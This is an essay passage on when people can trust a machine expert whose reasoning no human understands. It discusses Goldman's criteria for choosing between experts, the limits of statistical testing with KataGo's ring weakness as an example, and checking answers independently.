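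The comparison is weaker for a machine whose reasons no human understands. Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree. He suggested listening to them argue, looking at their qualifications, interests and past records, and finding out what other experts think. Several of these methods work because other people understand the subject and can expose a bad doctor or physicist. If no person understands the medicine a machine uses, only other machines can expose its mistakes, and they may make the same ones.

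People can test machines much more thoroughly than human experts. Nobody can give a surgeon the same operation a thousand times under controlled conditions. If a machine solves 1,000 randomly chosen problems without a mistake, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 3 in 1,000 problems of that kind. But we learn little from this about how it would do on other kinds of problem, or on problems chosen by an opponent. The Go program KataGo, for example, had an excellent record against professionals before anyone discovered that it could not defend a ring of stones.

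An independent check avoids much of this difficulty. Someone who multiplies the two primes of RSA-2048 doesn't need to know how the machine found them or how often it has been right before. The dispute about opacity matters most for answers that nobody can check this way, such as a plan to reorganise a country's economy over thirty years. A machine might have an excellent record on shorter and simpler plans, but people would have to decide whether to trust this one before they saw how it turned out.
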